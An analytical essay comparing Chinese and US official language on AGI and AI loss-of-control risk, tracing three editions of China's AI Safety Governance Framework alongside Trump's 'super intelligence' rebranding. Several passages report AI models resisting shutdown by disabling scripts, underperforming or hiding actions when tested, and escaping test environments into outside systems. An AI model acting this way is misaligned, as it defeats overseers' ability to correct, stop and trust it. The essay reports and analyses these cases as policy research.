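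Alarming terms can also be uninformative. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, as the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that technology executives signed a separate accord under the new name. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, the order gives "super intelligence" the meaning that US law already gives AI. That definition, which Biden's order also used, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, including a program that recommends films.

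The order exempts old rules, contracts and grants. It gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sixty days, until 28 November, to draft a proper definition for Congress. If Congress adopts one that describes machines beyond human ability, American law will define superintelligence in a way the safety community would recognise. Until then, most uses of the term in new federal documents will refer to ordinary software.

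## China's plans and safety frameworks

China's national plans use the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, and the translation matters to US policy. If it means AGI, the plans have included human-level machines since 2017, and the US-China commission's proposal that the United States race to build AGI looks like a response. If it means general-purpose AI, the plans promote chatbots and robots, as many governments do.

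### One phrase in three official texts

*Tongyong* means "general" or "in common use" and does not specify a level of ability. Chinese journalists commonly use it to translate the title of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which covers models already on the market. Chinese companies also use it for the human-level AI they hope to build. Its meaning depends on the context, which changed between 2017 and 2026.

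The State Council, China's cabinet, mentioned general AI in its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017 (translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). The plan's list of theoretical research topics includes data-driven mathematical models and theories of general AI (数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论). The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* treats this as evidence that the Communist Party's idea of the AI frontier "has always encompassed AGI models".

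The OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan* summarises the dated goals in China's 2017 plan, which were to match competitors by 2020, lead the world in some fields by 2025, and become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an industry worth a trillion yuan. All of these goals concern China's rank and the size of its industry. The plan also includes a theory of "general" AI as one research topic, but in 2017 the term most naturally described AI that is not built for a single task.

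The second text is one sentence from the Politburo, the Party's two dozen most senior officials. The official account of its meeting on 28 April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, includes the instruction 要重视通用人工智能发展 ("attach importance to the development of *tongyong* AI"), followed by calls to build an environment for innovation and to guard against risks. In May, Beijing's city government published measures to promote *tongyong* AI that covered computing power, training data and large models. The officials who had to act on the sentence took it to mean technology like ChatGPT, so "general-purpose AI" is the better translation here too. The leaders may well have had more than chatbots in mind, but nothing in the sentence shows that they did.

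The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, is harder to interpret. One sentence encourages innovation in multimodal AI (models that handle images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied AI such as robots, and swarm intelligence. It then adds 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths for" *tongyong* AI. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, interprets this as a commitment to AGI. A commenter replied that the phrase had been in Chinese plans since 2017 and was better translated as general-purpose AI.

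The case for translating the phrase as AGI is stronger in 2026 than it was before. By then general-purpose models were in everyday use in China, so planners had little need to explore a path to them. The technologies listed just before the phrase also look like steps towards something more capable. But 发展路径 ("development path") can also mean a way of developing an industry, in which case the planners were asking how best to develop a technology that already existed. AGI is probably the better translation, but this is less certain than the title of the LessWrong post suggests.

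Even on that reading, the planners set no date for AGI, did not define it, and gave it only half a sentence in about 140 pages. The half-sentence still matters, because five-year plans guide state spending and influence which provincial officials are promoted. It supports the claim that China's government now wants to find out how AGI might be built, but not the claim that China has had a programme to build it since 2017.

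Chinese specialists discuss AGI as something distinct from today's models. *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI. The think tank ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it thought loss of control was unlikely in the near term. None of the other Chinese documents described here comes as close to giving a timeline.

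### The first two frameworks

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a better record of official thinking about danger. National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards, published the first version in September 2024, the second in September 2025 and the third in September 2026. It did so under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

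The Chinese word for "safety" in the title, *anquan* (安全), also means "security". The committee therefore groups together the risks of data theft, foreign propaganda, interrupted chip supplies, chatbots inventing facts and machines escaping human control.

The last risk listed in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) is AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, "attempting to seize control from humans". It appears under "ethical risks", after discrimination and changes to the traditional social order. The official English text says "there is a risk" of this, while the Chinese text is slightly more guarded, saying that the possibility cannot be ruled out (不排除).

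The framework gives this scenario much less attention than familiar hazards. Its remedies for ethical risks start with filtering training data, which would do little to stop an AI that was copying itself. Its treatment of weapons is more practical. It warns that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposes keeping sensitive data on those subjects out of training. Biden's executive order had described nearly the same danger eleven months earlier.

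The phrase "loss of control" also appears elsewhere in version 1.0, with a more ordinary meaning. There it is listed with degraded performance and interrupted service as something improper use or an outside attack might cause in a self-driving car or a power grid. The Chinese word, *shikong* (失控), can describe either a machine that malfunctions or one that defies people. Like *tongyong*, it can make Chinese officials look closer to the safety community than they are, so each use needs checking.

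In version 2.0 the committee clearly meant the second. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, it described a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, after which an AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. Version 1.0 had linked the danger only to the fast development of AI in general. A sudden leap is much closer to what the safety community calls an intelligence explosion, though the committee did not explain what would cause it.

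The revised framework also added a fifth governance principle, "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控), to the original four. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development. In another commentary there, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote that the framework protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival, according to China Daily (2025). These commentaries are good evidence of how the regulator was happy for people to read the principle, but they are weaker evidence than the principle itself, which need not mean everything the commentators say it does.

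Most of the other changes were about method. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European office that follows Chinese standards, highlights a finer classification of risks and a set of principles for grading them. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment describe version 2.0 as a roadmap for standards. They found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The concern about open-source models bears directly on China's own industry, because its leading companies publish many of their models for anyone to download.

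### "Already": the 2026 edition

The biggest change comes in the preface of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which says that AI has already shown (已显现) a self-accelerating trend, in which models and algorithms learn and optimise on their own and recursively improve themselves. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed people's ability to foresee and control it.

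English accounts can misstate which claims in the framework are uncertain. According to the summary printed with Thorbecke (2026), *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, the framework warns that AI "may show" such a trend. The Chinese text describes the trend as already present and expresses uncertainty only about whether people will lose control as a result.

The drafters' phrase for recursive self-improvement, 自我递归提升, means the same as the usual Chinese term, 递归自我改进, which had been in the Chinese business press for months. Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), a July article on AI that builds itself, said a complete loop would need a system that finds its own weaknesses, proposes and makes the changes, passes an independent evaluation, and needs less human labour with each cycle. It concluded that the public examples were only partial by that standard. TC260 did not define how much of the loop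 it meant. "A trend" of self-improvement could describe the partial version, so the committee's sentence claims less than the AI Futures group's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

The idea had also reached senior politicians before it reached the framework. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference reports that Zheng Nanning, the expert who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned at the conference of losing control through recursive self-improvement. Version 2.0 of the framework, two months later, included the leap but apparently did not attribute it to recursive self-improvement, as Version 3.0 does.

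Two new phrases in the principles concern the severity of AI risks. One commits China to actively studying 应对人工智能灾难性风险的共识性准则 (consensus guidelines for dealing with catastrophic AI risks). The principles do not define "catastrophic" or commit China to agreeing to any guidelines. The other phrase is 人类生存发展 (human survival and development), which version 3.0 adds to a list of what must be protected through timely action. In version 1.0 the list covered national security, the public interest and individual rights.

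The most specific new material is a box on "unexpected autonomous behaviour". Citing industry reports, the drafters describe models that refused instructions to shut down and kept working by modifying or disabling the shutdown script. They also describe models that noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done, and others that broke out of isolated test environments to improve their scores and got into real outside systems. The drafters conclude that such behaviour makes AI harder to control or interrupt and safety tests harder to trust.

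The examples in the box come from the safety community. The first closely resembles an experiment that the American nonprofit Palisade Research published in 2025, in which OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged the script meant to shut it down. The break-outs resemble incidents of summer 2026, such as one in July, mentioned by Reuters, in which escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model repository Hugging Face. The box shows that a committee working for the regulator found this foreign evidence credible enough to print in an official document, but it is not independent Chinese evidence that models behave this way.

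The framework also moved the subject of AI escaping control. In 2024 it came last among the ethical risks. The 2026 edition lists models that deceive their testers among the basic safety risks of models, in the same short list as invented facts and malicious inputs. It also gives agents their own section and a separate appendix on managing their risks. Wen Yuheng, a law professor, attributed the change to AI's progress since late 2025 from answering questions to carrying out tasks, in a state television interview about the new edition (CCTV News, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026).

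The key passages from the three editions, with the Chinese beside a plain translation, are:

| Edition | Chinese | English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0, September 2024 | 不排除 | It cannot be ruled out (that AI copies itself, seeks power and competes with people for control) |
| 2.0, September 2025 | 可信应用、防范失控 | Trustworthy application, preventing loss of control |
| 3.0, September 2026, preface | 自我递归提升的自加速态势 | A self-accelerating trend of recursive self-improvement |
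| 3.0, principles | 灾难性风险的共识性准则 | Consensus guidelines on catastrophic risks |
| 3.0, box on models | 拒绝停止服务 | Refused to stop service |

### The five questions, edition by edition

| Question | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI or beyond? | AI that becomes self-aware, with no label | A sudden "leap" in intelligence | Recursively self-improving AI; the preface and principles do not use *tongyong* AI |
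| A date? | None, only "in the future" | None | None, but self-acceleration has "already" appeared |
| A mechanism? | AI gathers resources, copies itself and tries to take control | The same, after the leap | Self-improvement outruns people; models deceive testers and resist shutdown |
| A severity? | People lose control | Threat to human survival, in the commentaries | "Catastrophic" risk; human survival and development |
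| A policy consequence? | General safeguards | A principle of preventing loss of control; graded risks | Study shared guidelines, manage the risks of agents, keep AI under human control |

The framework's account of how AI could cause a catastrophe has changed most. Version 1.0's scenario would have seemed a little like science fiction to people in the AI safety community, especially the part about self-awareness, which few researchers think an AI would need to be dangerous. Version 3.0 describes AI that speeds up its own development and models that behave well only while someone is watching, the two things that worry that community most.

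TC260 still gives no forecast of AGI or of anything else, but its position on timing has shifted slightly. In 2024 the heading of the relevant passage was about AI becoming uncontrollable "in the future". The committee now writes "already", so it no longer treats the danger as a matter for the future. This is modest evidence against the hypothesis that official texts have changed only their words for risk.

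The remedies support the hypothesis better. The principles in version 3.0 call for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for AI to stay under human control at all times. They set no capability level at which a company should pause, and they include nothing like the EU code's commitment to withhold a model whose risks are unacceptable. Drafters who believed that self-acceleration had begun and might outrun human control could be expected to ask for such limits.

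### Constants

The committee's 2024 principles included "Prioritize the innovative development of AI". The 2026 principles make that development the first priority (第一要务). The wording echoes the Party's standard formula that development is its first priority in governing the country, so a technical committee could hardly have left it out. Both editions also describe preventing risk as the starting point and the final goal. Chinese officials can cite either principle with full authority, and the text does not establish which takes precedence when they conflict.

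Professor Wen sees no conflict between innovation and safety. In the English version of the interview, China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen argues that precaution should rise and fall with the risks that innovation reveals, and that innovation without safety could become destructive. This rule is sensible for most products but works less well for self-improving AI, because if the AI improves quickly, there may be little time between finding a risk and needing the precaution.

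The complaint about American export controls also appears in every version that can be compared. Versions 1.0 and 3.0 both list supply-chain risk and attribute it to certain countries using export restrictions to disrupt the global supply of chips, software and tools. Many people in the safety community regard those restrictions as a way to slow a dangerous race, but Chinese safety documents list them as a safety risk.

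On 14 September 2026, the day TC260 released version 3.0, which warned that AI might outrun human control, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun rebuked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei had written an essay on the risks of AI that also presented its development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes (Lim, 2026, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*). The ministry dismissed his idea of a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). The warning and the rebuke are compatible if Chinese officials accept much of Amodei's account of the risks but suspect that a slowdown would lock in an American lead.

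The framework also remains voluntary guidance, so companies that ignore it break no law. Wen called it a yardstick for regulators supervising companies, and suggested that firms that follow it will earn customers' trust. It may matter more in practice than "voluntary" suggests, because Chinese AI companies depend on regulators' goodwill to launch public services. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator has been in no hurry to add to its binding rules on generative AI, and keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates.

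### Rules for agents and a promised law

In May 2026 China's internet regulator and other departments issued joint guidelines on AI agents, which act on a user's behalf with much more autonomy than a chatbot. According to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, the guidelines say developers must get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over agents' autonomous decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and software flaws.

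The surrounding terms suggest that *shikong* here mostly means malfunction. Even so, the safety community would want the duties in the guidelines, which require that someone be able to notice when an agent is misbehaving and stop it. The guidelines have more authority than TC260's framework because government departments issued them directly. They probably create no new punishments, since guidelines cannot do so under Chinese administrative law, but officials can use them to interpret existing laws.

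TC260 had done some of the groundwork in a 90-page report on AI agents. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes the eleven threats the report identified, mostly everyday ones such as leaked data, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. The report also proposed limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* calls this step-by-step method a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators write a narrow rule for each new technology. Their other subjects in 2026 include AI companions and the labelling of AI-generated content.

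China has moved much more slowly on a general AI law. The State Council's 2023 and 2024 plans included sending a draft to the legislature, but its 2025 plan did not. Legislators instead added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. Concordia AI judges in *AI Safety in China #23* that this clause signals the importance of AI without creating new binding duties for developers.

The government returned to AI legislation in 2026. In August Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. The news site ifeng reported that on 3 November the national economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. That promise is somewhat stronger, but it came with no draft, deadline or indication of whether the law would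 cover loss of control. Given the fate of the earlier plans, it is weak evidence that a law is near. Legal scholars have been circulating their own drafts, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* listed more of them in October. Legislators could borrow from these drafts, but the drafts are not evidence of what they will adopt.

If China passes the law, legislators will have to decide which of the risks TC260 lists should carry legal duties and fines. Making the principle on loss of control binding would bring China closer to the EU's position than anything it has published so far. If the law covered only labels, data and content, that would suggest that the frameworks' boldest passages never had much support outside the committee and its regulator.

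### Reading a series

The editions of TC260's framework are easier to compare over time than American texts, because they share a title, a structure and a time of year for publication. An American executive order by one president and a defence statute under another differ in purpose, author and legal force. TC260 drafted each edition with the previous one to hand, so the new passages are deliberate, approved additions. The repetition also helps to distinguish real concerns from routine language. Praise for development appears in every edition almost regardless of events, while the passages on loss of control have grown each time.

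Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, shortly after version 3.0 came out, might have affected a phrase or two, but it doesn't explain the release date or the direction of the changes. All three editions appeared in the second or third week of September, the first two at the national cybersecurity week, when no such summit was expected. This makes it less likely that the warning about catastrophic risk was a gesture for the talks.

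TC260 publishes each version of the framework, but different organisations have drafted them, and outsiders cannot tell from the texts who wrote the new sentences. MLex's *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls* (2025) reports that the national computer emergency response centre led the drafting of version 2.0. For version 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the regulator's own data and technology centre, and unnamed research institutes and companies. Some of the changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 could therefore reflect a change of authors.

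State broadcaster CCTV interviewed an official from each of the two named bodies for *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (CCTV News, 2026). Wang Zhiwei, of the data and technology centre, spoke about poisoned training data, hidden flaws in open-source components and the lack of regular professional testing of safeguards. Li Yangchun, of the academy, described a system of company self-assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Neither is quoted on self-improving AI or catastrophic risk. Perhaps the interviewers didn't ask, or perhaps the framework's passages on these subjects came from elsewhere in the drafting group and matter less to the officials who will apply it.

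Foreign research is one likely source of the framework's ideas. A 2025 report on AI safety by the state-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology had authors with ties to the industry and public security ministries, and it cited work by a German research centre on ways to get round chatbots' safeguards. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* takes this as a sign that Chinese policymakers follow the field abroad closely. Ideas may also pass from the framework up to leaders. The distinction between AI's inherent and derivative risks, which organises versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the framework, appeared in Xi's Shanghai speech in July 2026. Two months after version 3.0, the Party journal *Qiushi* published an essay on an "intelligence explosion", discussed in jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). This pattern would fit equally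 well with leaders reading the technical committee's work or with the committee having learned from leaders' aides what they wanted to hear.

How far companies follow the framework is harder still to establish, since it has no signatories and regulators publish no record of compliance. Seventeen Chinese companies have endorsed a separate set of safety commitments, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, but test results are less reassuring. Reuters reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, got out of the closed environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. Concordia AI, which also tests leading models, found in its report for the first quarter of 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

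Chinese companies also want recursive self-improvement, which the preface of version 3.0 warns about. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu, one of the country's leading developers, aims to make its next model "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The framework does not forbid either company from pursuing it, and the first priority in its principles, innovative development, arguably encourages them.

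## Leaders' speeches and state media

A leader's speech is not binding, but once a leader has raised a subject, officials and editors lower down can safely raise it too. The order and length of the remarks also give some idea of what matters most to the speaker.

Americans have a practical reason to study Chinese leaders' speeches. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes an argument often heard in conversations about AI safety: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. The last claim depends on what Chinese leaders believe. Thompson found that many people who defend it begin by admitting they know little about China, and that several AI experts had long insisted the country was not "AGI-pilled", slang for taking the prospect of AGI seriously.

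### Xi in Shanghai

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026. In Xinhua's English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), Xi compares AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and asks how people should "get along with thinking machines". He then makes four points, on innovation, risk, the diversity of civilisations and global governance.

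On risk, Xi calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and "ensure that AI is always under human control". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute quotes him as speaking of forestalling loss of control, a phrase that Xinhua's translation does not use in the passage on risk. The difference matters a little, because speaking of forestalling loss of control seems to imply that he sees a particular danger coming, while Xinhua's wording states an aim and leaves open how likely the danger is.

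Xi had also stated this aim before. In 2018 he told the Politburo that AI had to be safe, reliable and controllable, and his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 asked countries to keep AI under human control at all times. The Shanghai sentence therefore repeats a position nearly three years old and is not a new move towards the safety community. The repetition shows that the phrase has become standard official language, which helps explain why TC260 could build on it in its frameworks.

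Xi uses one of his five sentences on risk to oppose countries that overstretch "the national security concept" and put their own security above that of others. Chinese officials usually say this about American export controls. His concrete promises are all about development: 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI cooperation centres with six regional groupings, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. On this evidence, Xi's priorities are growth and China's standing among poorer countries, and he treats control of AI as a condition that both must meet.

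### A scientist in *People's Daily*

Six months earlier, People's Daily, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, had published a much more alarming piece. *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence", 2026) is a dialogue from 9 January between Peng Fei, a commentator at the paper, and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also runs a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance. China Daily published English excerpts in February as *Superintelligence development* (2026).

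Zeng defines AGI as a tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence and has broad uses. He describes superintelligence as close to a living being that would surpass people in every respect and develop its own consciousness. If its goals differed even slightly from human values, he argues, its abilities could amplify the difference into a catastrophe. He expects today's main method of teaching models human values, training them on people's ratings of their answers, to fail on a superintelligence. He would rather it developed its own empathy and moral intuition than obeyed rules imposed from outside.

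He also wants an effective international institution to coordinate AI governance, and he thinks the countries with the most advanced AI have the greatest duty to prevent reckless development. He considers it "better to slow down a bit" than to risk an irreversible disaster.

Zeng gives no date, but otherwise he comes closer to the safety community's position than any other speaker in the Chinese official press described here. That is partly because he belongs to that community, having signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, so the evidence about the state is the decision to publish him. *China Daily* noted that the views were not necessarily its own, but *People's Daily* chose to interview him on this subject and printed the result. This suggests that by January 2026 it was acceptable for a Chinese scientist to recommend slower development in the Party's main newspaper.

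His distinction also suits Chinese planners. If AGI is a useful tool and only superintelligence is dangerous, a government can explore paths to AGI in its five-year plan and still worry about superintelligence. Jacquesthibs similarly has the impression that Chinese AI companies are increasingly "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Many people in the safety community think this is a mistake because they expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI.

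### American warnings in the Chinese press

In September 2026 Global Times, a nationalist tabloid in the *People's Daily* group, reported on an Axios story in which three Anthropic researchers warned that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The article also noted that the researchers did not consider the threat high or imminent at present. Its headline called this an American "doomsday warning", in quotation marks. Guangming Online, the website of another Party newspaper, republished the article. Cowhig (2026) translates the opening of the Global Times article in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*.

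The article shows that editors were willing to put the idea of extinction in front of ordinary readers. It is weaker evidence of what the editors thought of the idea, because they presented it as news about Americans. A few days later, the Foreign Ministry rebuked Amodei. Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, writes that Beijing sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. Zeng had also recommended slowing down, but he was a Chinese scientist telling a Chinese newspaper that every country should do so.

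On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI. According to *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026), he put deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" first, as threats to social stability, followed by cyberattacks that would make it easier to steal personal data. He did not mention human extinction. Chen is much more powerful than a newspaper's interviewee, so the omission is a reason to doubt that extinction was a high priority in Beijing that autumn.

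### The *Qiushi* essay

Two months later the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi* (求是, "Seeking Truth"), did mention human survival. The Central Committee publishes it twice a month, and its issues usually open with an article by Xi. Issue 22 of 2026 included Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). The journal's website published the article on 16 November.

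Nearly all the attention abroad has gone to one sentence. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of slipping free of human constraints (已有脱离人类约束的迹象). Qing Yuan adds that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI may develop goals that differ from what people expect, and major risks threatening human survival (威胁人类生存) might even appear.

Qing Yuan presents the signs of escape as a fact, but qualifies the claims about goals and survival with "may" (有可能) and "might even" (甚至可能). The intelligence explosion has no "may" attached, but it is only the setting in which the other things might happen. The translation is too doubtful to conclude that *Qiushi* now treats an explosion as a certainty.

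*Baofa* (爆发) means an outbreak or sudden burst, and people use it for epidemics, volcanoes and booms. The usual Chinese translation of I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" is 智能爆炸, which uses the word for a bomb going off. Jacquesthibs reports that some Chinese readers take the *Qiushi* phrase as a looser "intelligence burst", which could simply mean the rapid progress of AI in recent years. The missing "may" fits this reading well, since a writer would not need to hedge about progress that is already visible.

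Other parts of the essay favour the stronger reading. Qing Yuan earlier describes AI as able to improve through its own iterations, and says advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution (持续自我进化). TC260 had published its sentence on recursive self-improvement only two months before. Whatever *baofa* means exactly, the writer had self-improving AI in mind. The text supports the claims that AI is improving itself and that this might end badly, but not the claim that the Party expects a runaway explosion in the safety community's sense.

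Qing Yuan gives no date for any of this. The sentence is part of a list of dangers that cross borders, and it follows fake audio of politicians, automated attacks on city water systems and power grids, and weapons that act without human orders. The essay uses the list to argue that no country can manage such risks alone. It then describes obstacles to cooperation, including slow negotiations, overlapping forums and "individual countries" that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs. The extinction warning therefore helps support a case that Chinese diplomats were already making, for global governance through the United Nations and against American restrictions.

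The essay proposes mild remedies for a danger of that size and doesn't ask anyone to slow down. Qing Yuan wants AI itself to help monitor risks and respond to emergencies, so that governance keeps up with the technology. He also wants governments to draw safety red lines, though the essay doesn't specify any, and to leave industry reasonable room to experiment. The passage on control repeats Xi's Shanghai speech almost word for word. For international cooperation, Qing Yuan advises starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, to build trust.

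Starting with the easy subjects makes some sense, because China and the United States distrust each other and a failed negotiation on the hardest subject could make things worse. But if models are already escaping their constraints, cooperation on weather forecasts will do nothing about that for some time. A reader from the safety community would expect a writer who believed this was happening to put tests of escaping models, or at least an exchange of information about them, near the top of the list.

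### How much the byline and the journal count for

Chinese Party media often publish important commentary under pen names, which let informed readers tell whose view they are reading. *Qiushi*'s best-known pen name is Qiu Shi (秋石), which sounds much like the journal's title but is written with different characters. Articles under that name carry the editors' authority. Qing Yuan's byline lists no post or institution and also looks like a pen name, but readers don't know it as the journal's own voice. Qing Yuan's essay carries less authority than an article by Xi or a signed piece by a minister, but more than an interview with a scientist.

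Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the passage the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. *Qiushi* exists to explain the Party's thinking to its own officials. Zeng's warning in January was more detailed, but it was one scientist's opinion, and TC260's frameworks are technical guidance.

jacquesthibs also reports a more cautious reading, that the essay expresses the journal's own view and marks no change of policy. The remedies and Chen Yixin's essay both support this reading. The two readings are compatible, because Sheehan's is about how far official language has gone and the cautious one is about what the government will do. An official who wants to propose tests for self-improving AI can now cite *Qiushi* to show that the subject is respectable. If the leadership had adopted the view, the sentence would probably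 appear next in a Politburo readout or a speech by Xi, and then in the government's promised AI law.

### Trump, from hoax to guardrails

On 14 September 2026, the day TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework, Donald Trump called the fear of AI taking over a hoax. In RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), an AFP report, he calls himself the "Hoax Buster" who would disprove the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world, with robots marching into cities. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he considered himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI and saw a conspiracy behind efforts to limit AI.

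Walker (2026) reports in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* that Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the people predicting AI would kill everyone were the same people who had predicted death from global warming. He rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology and promised to "encourage it, not rein it in". He also said that AI would be bigger than the industrial revolution and that "we have to be careful".

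Those last two remarks show that Trump did not deny everything. AI that matters more than the industrial revolution is transformative AI by definition, so he agreed with the safety community about the scale of the change, and he expected a bigger change than most of the economists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel would. He disagreed with the safety community about whether the change could be a catastrophe. He was already calling for care in September, so his later talk of guardrails was less of a reversal than it seemed.

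By 19 September he was also calling for a new body to deal with the subject, an "AI Force". The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October he announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) calls it the Super Intelligence Task Force and reports that it has recently announced guidance on AI compliance. The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that he was more worried about foreign adversaries, as the Commerce Department was in June, than about models that nobody controls, though an intelligence director could work on those too.

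In early November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. He told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The next day, after meeting Xi, he spoke of "joint guardrails". He had also begun to say that super intelligence "might be too super".

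Trump therefore moved from describing the risk as a hoax to describing it as something that needs managing, but he still opposed binding rules. Walker reports that Trump's advisers had warned that public distrust of AI could hurt Republicans in the November elections. Trump was also preparing to meet Xi, and guardrails were something the two could agree on. Either pressure could explain the shift without his having changed his mind about extinction.

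Trump's speeches are also a poor guide to his administration's actions. Someone who knew only his September speeches would not have expected the June export controls.

### What "super intelligence" now means

Trump told the General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". A week later he signed the renaming order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Giella quotes his explanation that today's systems go far beyond what people imagined when they coined the old term and "increasingly amplify human ingenuity". This describes a tool that makes people more capable, whereas the safety community uses "superintelligence" to mean a machine that no longer needs people.

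Walker writes that the rebranding came amid protests over data centres and worries about jobs, and that Trump had polled his followers on a new name, with "superior intelligence" receiving at least one vote. The White House did not reply when Axios asked whether he meant to invoke the existing concept. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president used the event to praise working with AI companies over regulating them. The simplest explanation is that Trump wanted a more attractive name for an unpopular technology and picked one that already had a meaning.

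The new name, "Super Intelligence", has not replaced "AI". Trump called people who still said "AI" "the enemy", and Scribner (2026) pointed out in *Trump: Anyone saying "AI" is "THE ENEMY!"* that the White House still used the term. Giella found both terms on government websites. The State Department calls Pax Silica, a programme on AI supply chains, its flagship effort on "Super Intelligence", but uses "AI" four times further down the page. In one announcement about super intelligence, six of the twelve Energy Department science projects have "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government does.

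Some members of Congress are defending the older meaning of "superintelligence". Representative Ted Lieu promised that Congress would not say "SI" unless it was referring to a model close to, or past, "the high bar of super intelligence". In the same week Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence, which under the definition in Trump's order would also outlaw programs that recommend films. Giella, writing on 6 December, still gives the old statutory definition of AI as the meaning of the new term, a week after the deadline for the president's science adviser to draft a proper definition.

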